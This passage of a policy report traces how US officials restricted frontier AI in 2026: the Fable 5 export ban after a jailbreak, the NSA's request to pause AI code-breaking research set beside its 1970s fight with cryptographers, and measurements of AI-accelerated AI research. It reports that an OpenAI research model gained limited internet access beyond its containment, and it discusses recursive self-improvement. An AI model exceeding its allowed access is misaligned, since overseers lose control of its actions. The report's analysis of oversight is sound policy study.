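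Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over who was using Mythos. According to a Washington Post report summarized by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that were to get access, and officials approved the list. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. Anthropic cut off the South Korean company's access when the government asked.

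The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the proposal predated the jailbreak, and Amazon's finding gave supporters of the controls an opportunity, much as policy-window theory would predict. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advises some caution, because Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is Amazon's executive chairman, and the story makes Amazon's role look smaller. But the White House separately told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the same company's access. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic removed the company without any such threat.

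There is some evidence against this explanation. The government's formal demand did not mention the Korean company, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, and Anthropic says the White House never brought up Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. But the way the controls ended fits a dispute over users. Mythos 5 came back first, and only for organizations on a list that Lutnick could change at any time. This gave the government control over the list it had been arguing about with Anthropic.

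Political hostility is the hardest explanation to test, because the officials involved deny it. Sacks and the White House said the decision had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth undermined that denial by writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The ban also did not cover GPT-5.5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on the first night Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the ban was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

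Yet Bessent, who passed along Amazon's warning, had helped repair relations with Anthropic that spring, and government agencies were still using its models during the ban. If the administration had wanted to destroy the company, it probably would not have let Fable 5 return so soon. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also had to accept limits on its next model. The government politely asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, but Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request before it received its order.

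The record best supports a combination of causes. Mythos had made officials afraid of this class of model, and the dispute over its users had made them doubt Anthropic's judgement. When Amazon reported the jailbreak, they had little patience for the company's argument that the jailbreak was minor. Hostility may have made them harsher, but the order can be explained without it. A lab that officials trusted might have fixed the same flaw in a few days and kept its model online.

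### What outlasted the ban

The government's compulsory limit on access, step 3 on the scale of control, lasted 18 days. The government imposed it within about a day of the warning, whereas its response to Mythos Preview had taken eight weeks to produce a voluntary scheme. It could act faster this time partly because it used a letter. Kessler told Congress that the department can issue such a letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which export licences normally require. Lutnick could therefore act before the government had agreed on what a safe model would look like, and agencies spent the following weeks working that out with Anthropic.

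The remaining arrangement is closer to steps 1 and 2, since Anthropic has promised to report misuse and to let officials test its most important models before release. This resembles the incomplete retreat Higgs described. No statute requires these commitments, and for now they depend mainly on the threat of another letter. A later administration could let them lapse, as happened with Biden's reporting rule.

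That threat also made the voluntary June order less voluntary in practice. A US official told Axios that the export controls had been "effective" in getting Anthropic to cooperate, and by July officials were considering a new body to vet models. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order.

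## The NSA and code-breaking research, 1977–1981 and 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the US government asked leading labs to stop research into using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. It had not asked labs to stop a line of research after Mythos Preview or during the Fable 5 dispute. The request came from the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The agency had tried to slow down civilian cryptographers once before, in the late 1970s, after university researchers began to publish the kind of work it was used to doing alone. That attempt produced a voluntary review system, which faded within a decade.

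### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. Each person has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

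In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built RSA, a practical version of public-key encryption. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Banks, web browsers and messaging services came to depend on problems like this being hard to solve. Mathematicians have never proved that they are hard, and Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky.

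### A letter and two secrecy orders

In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA and invited readers to send MIT a stamped envelope for the full paper, which thousands did. A month earlier, Joseph Meyer had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's work. Meyer warned that cryptography fell under weapons export rules, so people might need government permission to publish on it or discuss it with foreigners at a conference. The letter gave a home address and no employer, but *Science* magazine soon found that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency denied having asked for the letter, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone.

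The letter had an effect for a few months. The MIT group stopped mailing its paper until lawyers had looked at the rules. Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend a professor than a student, so Hellman presented two students' papers at a Cornell University symposium that October.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography.

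The NSA had a stronger legal tool for controlling inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid inventors to disclose their own work if a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security, even when the government paid for none of the work. In April 1978 the office issued two such orders at the NSA's request, and anyone who broke one risked two years in prison. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had applied to patent an encryption device. The other went to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who, with three partners, had designed a voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. They hoped to sell it to ordinary telephone and radio users for about $100.

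Both men went to the press. The chancellor of Davida's university, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June. Nicolai had no university behind him, and his order stayed in place until October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error and described the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to hold a line that civilians had already crossed.

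### Inman's appeal and the 1981 review

Inman had taken over the agency in July 1977 and decided to argue its case in public, which earlier directors had avoided. In 1978 he told *Science* that he wanted a dialogue with academics and would like powers over cryptography resembling those the government had over nuclear research. In a January 1979 speech he argued that unrestrained publication could harm the country by helping foreign governments protect messages that the NSA was reading or find weaknesses in American codes.

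The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group to look for a compromise. Baum co-chaired it, and its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group decided against a compulsory system and in February 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and a five-member committee would advise on disagreements, but authors would remain free to publish.

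Davida dissented. He argued that the restraints were unnecessary and would discourage research, and that the agency could do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

### Why the review faded

The arrangement resembled the one physicists set up in 1940 to keep fission research out of print. But the physicists had been a small group with a common enemy, whereas cryptography was becoming an international profession. An annual conference began in Santa Barbara in 1981, and Europeans started their own the next year. Researchers in Germany or Israel had little reason to consult an American intelligence agency before publishing. Banks and computer companies also wanted better encryption, so the NSA was asking researchers to hold back work that had paying customers.

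Many Americans sent the NSA their papers for review. The agency seldom objected, and it had no power to penalize those who published anyway. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. By then, few researchers treated review as a normal part of publishing.

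The NSA's attempt therefore delayed some papers by months and stopped very little. The damage from publication is harder to judge because the agency has never said which foreign messages it could no longer read. But strong public encryption also let people shop and bank online, a benefit hardly anyone considered in 1977.

### An attack on a candidate standard

In 2026 researchers again made faster progress than the NSA expected, this time at breaking codes. The world was already replacing much of its public-key cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses the replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, through a public process in which anyone may try to break the candidates.

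One candidate was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Human experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

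Halving the strength of a key makes a code far more than twice as easy to break. A code that once took about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would now take about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large organization. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude also sped up a known attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for protecting stored and transmitted data. Neither result affected a system in use, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

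Outsiders could check the main result, the attack on HAWK. Green (2026), a cryptographer, points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to verify. Green welcomed AI's new ability to break codes. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that it could hardly have come at a better time, because the world was in the middle of choosing new codes.

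There is no public sign that the government restricted anything because of HAWK. Anthropic had weakened a proposal that nobody depended on, and NIST's process existed to find such problems before people started using the candidates.

### The request to pause

The labs also had findings they did not publish. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), describes private conversations with the Trump administration that had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

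The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays The New York Times's report that the NSA wanted any remaining research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had also spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards itself, so it did not depend entirely on what the companies told it.

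The fullest account of the pause is a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic stopped in October. Google's work stopped in November. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, according to The Information, as summarized by Faisal. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

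Chen's remark makes it hard to separate the agency's influence from the companies' own fears. A manager with that belief might well have stopped the work without being asked.

### A warning without details

The first official public statement came on Wednesday 2 December, when the NSA advised the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency did not name the systems.

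On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director's office issued a more reassuring joint statement. They judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the NSA also told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. Some of these are widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

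Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight large technology companies endorsed it within hours, and NIST (2026) added its own statement the next day. The price of bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures to establish ownership, fell sharply.

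### What was broken

No one has publicly shown a break of any widely used code. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the codes that internet security depends on. A software update cannot fix these weaknesses, because they lie in the mathematics itself. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

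On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers describe a theoretical attack that would require an enormous quantum computer. Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The companies say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to these papers, which many readers assumed had alarmed the NSA. According to Faisal's summary, the Financial Times also reported that unpublished findings had prompted the warning.

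| Target | Publicly known result | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed signature standard | Key strength effectively halved | None on systems in use; its designers withdrew it |
| AES | Faster attack on a shortened version | None on the full version |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new NIST standards | Theoretical attack using a huge quantum computer | No practical break |
| Unnamed systems in current use | Weaknesses found; details secret | No immediate and widespread threat, according to officials |
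| RSA-2048, a common form of RSA | Not compromised, according to two unnamed people | None reported |

Experts have been guessing what the unnamed systems are. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume they would have to replace anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another family of public-key codes. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought the most common elliptic-curve codes were probably affected and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Prince's advice is consistent with the report about RSA-2048, since it can be sensible to replace a code before anybody breaks it.

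British cybersecurity officials have confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, so American companies and agencies are not the only sources for the story. But outsiders still cannot judge how large an advance the labs made. The HAWK result suggests that the models were finding things experts had missed. For the more important findings, outsiders must rely on statements from the labs and from officials who have seen the evidence.

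### Did the work stop?

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

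A day later Reuters reported that the three companies had already stopped, while VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. The timing is also unclear. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places the order to halt in the week before the warning, but also says that Anthropic stopped in October.

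The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The companies never denied a pause, and they acknowledged adding safeguards to keep their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a lab's own models won't help with such work, the lab has given up much of it, whether or not it calls this a pause. Anthropic published its lattice papers weeks after it had supposedly paused, so the halt did not cover everything. The company may have finished that research earlier, or the NSA may have cared mainly about codes already in wide use.

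Anthropic, Google and OpenAI most probably stopped the most sensitive work at the NSA's request. The evidence for this comes from a few anonymous sources, and the exact limits of the halt are unknown.

### The proposed rules

The NSA was also considering something more permanent. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, it had shown the companies proposals with three main elements:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
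- the NSA would get a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result
- labs would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

The first look is a reporting duty, which is step 1 on the scale of control, and the limit on customers is step 3. The clearances go furthest. Employees of defence contractors often need a clearance to see government secrets, but the government has rarely required one for theoretical science. The closest precedent in this history is Inman's wish for powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act.

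Classification would be especially awkward for foreign researchers. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work. Labs would have to seek exemptions for them or give the research to Americans. The export controls on Fable 5 had caused a similar problem in June.

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally handled controls on cryptographic exports. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion could also complicate any rule that stopped private researchers from publishing their own ideas, though such opinions do not bind courts. Reuters described mandatory clearances as potentially the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the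 use and export of many encryption programs.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, called the plan "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research". The companies would still own their models and pay their researchers, so it would not be nationalisation in the strict sense. But if only a small team under NSA oversight could do the work, the agency would have considerable influence over what the team studied, which comes close to state direction.

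### The argument for a pause

Intelligence officials told Axios they feared China might steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models hold far more valuable secrets than a university department did in 1977. Securing existing results would make theft less likely, but only preventing a discovery would rule out its theft.

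Replacing encryption also takes years. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, but most organizations have fewer staff and less money. An attack published in the meantime would expose many hospitals, water companies and small banks before they could protect themselves.

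Even a fast replacement would not protect old messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can break the codes. Those copies will stay encrypted with the old codes, so only delaying the attack can protect them. Since most secrets lose value with age, a delay of a few years would have some value.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said government officials were right to decide who should see what, and when. This was a concession, as OpenAI had objected in June to government approval of its customers.

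### The argument for continuing

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that labs should be careful about what they disclose. She wants them to coordinate with security agencies and give people time to repair their systems. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

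By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. The halt had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months by early December, which would be most of that lead if Chinese labs were working on the same problems. If the pause lasted until federal agencies finished replacing their codes in 2030, it would continue for years after rivals had caught up.

The NSA has a partial answer in the history of cryptography, because some mathematical secrets have lasted. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography by 1974 and kept their discovery secret until 1997, but their lead lasted only a few years before Stanford and MIT researchers published the idea. In the 1970s IBM engineers found a powerful method of attacking ciphers and agreed with the NSA not to reveal it. Academics did not publish the method until around 1990, so the Americans may have kept their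 lead for about sixteen years. However, very few civilians worked on codes then. By 2026 anyone with a capable model could attempt this research, including people using Chinese models whose weights are free to download.

A halt also stops researchers from testing the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Governments want everyone to move to these standards as quickly as possible, but Anthropic became slightly less confident in both after the November papers. If the standards have a serious flaw, it would be much better to find it before the whole world adopts them. Labs also test their models' code-breaking skill before release, and a lab that stopped those tests would know less about what the model it was releasing to the public could do.

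Supporters of the NSA's plan could reply that its small team would go on testing, but other people would have to trust the team's conclusions without seeing them. The NSA might also want to keep a weakness secret for its own spying. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as its public voice. He also thinks the official process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret is biased.

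In December the NSA told everyone to replace their encryption, which counts somewhat against the most suspicious reading, that it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But it withheld the names of the affected systems, so a company with limited money still could not tell which of them to replace first.

On the available evidence, the case for keeping the results secret for a while is much stronger than the case for a long halt. Secrecy gives defenders time whether or not rivals make the same discovery, while a halt helps only as long as they don't. A short pause to improve security against theft is easier to defend, and the NSA may have intended only that in October, but clearances would be hard to reconcile with a temporary measure.

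### A limit on research itself

This is the clearest AI case of step 4 on the scale of control (limits on research or publication). Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their training runs but left them free to proceed. The restrictions on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 determined who could use a finished model. In autumn 2026 the government wanted to influence which questions a lab's employees could investigate on the lab's own computers, even if the lab never sold or published the answers.

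Nobody has reported a penalty for refusing the NSA's request, but after the Fable 5 ban, the labs knew that refusing officials could harm them. The NSA had no comparable leverage over mathematicians in 1981, who could ignore its advice and post their papers the next morning.

The agency also had far fewer people to persuade in 2026. The 1981 review depended on the cooperation of every author in a growing field. The research that now worried the agency needed models and computing power that only a few companies had, and one manager's instruction could stop hundreds of people. This makes a pause easier to start than in the 1970s, though other labs will eventually have similar models.

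The order of events suggests that private disclosure set off the response. Anthropic published the HAWK attack in July, and no known restriction followed. The labs then told the NSA about weaknesses in systems that people were using, and by October, if Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had stopped. The public warning, the fall in bitcoin and the first press reports of a pause all came later. HAWK may still have made officials more receptive. The companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA reacted within days or months.

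Officials knew about this months before the public did, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The companies had strong reasons to tell officials privately. Publishing the weaknesses would have helped attackers, and the NSA could judge whether the weaknesses were real and warn the people running the most sensitive networks.

Secrecy also prevented the kind of lobbying that had weakened the June executive order. When the NSA asked for a pause, opponents had no published text to attack, and cryptographers outside the labs did not know that a decision was being made. By the time their objections began to appear in December, Anthropic's researchers had reportedly done no work on the subject for nearly two months.

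## Automated AI research

The NSA asked labs to stop one kind of research that AI had sped up. AI systems also increasingly do the work of AI researchers, which could make models improve faster at everything, including the hacking and code-breaking that had already alarmed officials. A government might therefore have more reason to control automated AI research than to control any other capability. But as of early December 2026, no American law or order limited how fast a lab could use AI to improve its models.

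### Faster progress is hard to see

When a lab automates part of its research, the first sign is that experiments finish sooner and the next model arrives earlier. Customers have received nothing new, and nobody has been hurt. An expert can show an official a program that takes over a test computer, but to notice a change in the speed of research, someone has to compare months of measurements with earlier ones, and the lab holds most of the data. Favaro and Clark (2026) argue in the Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself* that public tests show what a model can do, but only evidence from inside a company can show how much the model is speeding up the company's own research.

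Faster research also leaves officials less time to respond. Suppose a lab is two years of ordinary progress away from a model that the government would want to stop, and officials find out after six months. At the ordinary pace, they have 18 months left. If research goes twice as fast, the lab needs only 12 months, and officials have six months left. Doubling the speed cuts their time to a third because they still take six months to notice. At 1.7 times the ordinary pace, they would have about eight months, or less if each new model sped up work on the next.

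A lead over another country would also grow in value. If research moved twice as fast, a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress at the old pace. A government that understood this might want to protect its labs' methods from spies, hold back a rival, or make sure its own agencies got the newest models first.

### Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI

Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* in early June, within days of Trump's executive order on frontier models. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

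Their evidence came partly from public tests. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later it could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Claude wrote four-fifths of the code Anthropic put into use.

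The code figure is less impressive than it sounds, since AI may write longer programs without accomplishing more. Anthropic itself called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated that it still implied more than a doubling of each researcher's output. But Kwa assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the calculation. Even if researchers got twice as much done, progress might not double, because they also need chips to run experiments.

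*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. There is no public sign that the government acted on this warning. A week later, it forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that exposed abilities several weaker models also had. Officials evidently found it easier to act on a specific failure than on a warning about a trend, even though the trend could have much larger consequences.

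### Comparing models with expert researchers

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, an ability that AI researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability with eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The study recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two of them tried each task.

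Neither the experts nor the models being tested wrote any code. They described each experiment in words, and another AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out and reported the results before they designed the next one. This separation was meant to keep a model from winning just because it was a better programmer. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

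The main score compares the computing time needed to reach the same result. If the best expert on a task needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best experts, though perhaps only slightly. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

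By this measure, the best models doubled their score every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of the final results alone, ignoring how much computing each attempt had used. That score doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no significant change in the trend. The experiment therefore shows a capability jump only when computing use is taken into account. The measure that includes it may matter more to a lab that is short of chips, because a more efficient researcher gets more out of each chip.

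The tasks were tidier than real research because models could check their progress against a clear score and were not asked to choose a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, which makes this finding weaker evidence against the models.

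### The estimate that changed the forecasts

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying the speed of its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

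According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main index, which combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

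Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The direction of the change seems fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain, and the share due to AI is even more uncertain.

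Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model for forecasting AI progress had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

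Their main forecast concerns the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

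The group's views had changed several times that year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved the expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

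The November forecast relies on METR's report more than on any other evidence, so it does not independently confirm METR's estimate. If AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration, the case for 2027 would weaken. But the group also tried simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in research taste and in the share of its work that Anthropic had automated, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. The exact year is doubtful, but the possibility that officials have only a year or two to prepare is worth taking seriously.

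### Pauses inside the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without a government order. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

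On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. This rule directly targets automated research by delaying the point at which one model starts helping to build the next.

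The delays are short. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. But the pauses show that a lab can stop a large training run quickly when its managers want to, which is relevant to a government considering a compulsory limit.

Of these measures, OpenAI's September pause came closest to a response to a demonstration, because the company stopped work after something unexpected happened. But the incident was mainly a failure of containment, and nobody has shown that it reflected a jump in the model's ability. Anthropic acted because of a trend. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down.

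### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force because he was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They would report to Trump and Susie Wiles.

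Trump's stated reasons were to keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, even though choosing an intelligence chief might suggest that officials had seen something alarming. The force was to coordinate federal work and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. None of this limits what a lab may do, so the announcement does not rank on the scale of control.

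The force also followed a voluntary agreement. In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord that would, in effect, let the industry police itself. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. METR published its findings about Anthropic a month after Trump created the force, so the force cannot have been a response to the report. Officials may have known about private results, but the Associated Press's account of Trump's announcement did not mention him referring to a new capability or to OpenAI's September incident.

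### A legal limit on the pace of progress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

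| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Furthest step on the scale of control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Step 3, limits on release |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Step 3, limits on release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Step 4, limits on research |

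The first two proposals focus on models that a lab wants to release. They would do little about a model that a lab used only to build its successor, unless the regulator could also block internal use. The SAFE AI Act would address this more directly by letting the government require a lab to improve its models more slowly, even if the lab planned to release nothing. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

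The regulator would need an agreed way to measure the pace of progress before it could enforce a limit. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis, so if the law allowed 1.5 times, Anthropic could be within the limit or far over it. The pace also depends on what is measured. In TasteVal, leading models recently doubled their efficiency every three months but the quality of their results only every 15 months. A lab would argue for the measure that made its progress look slowest. Officials could instead limit something easier to count, such as the computing power a lab uses for training, but the lab might then keep improving its models through better methods.

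Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. In the example of the lab two years from a dangerous model, the 18-month delay was just short enough at the ordinary pace of research, but a year too long at double speed.

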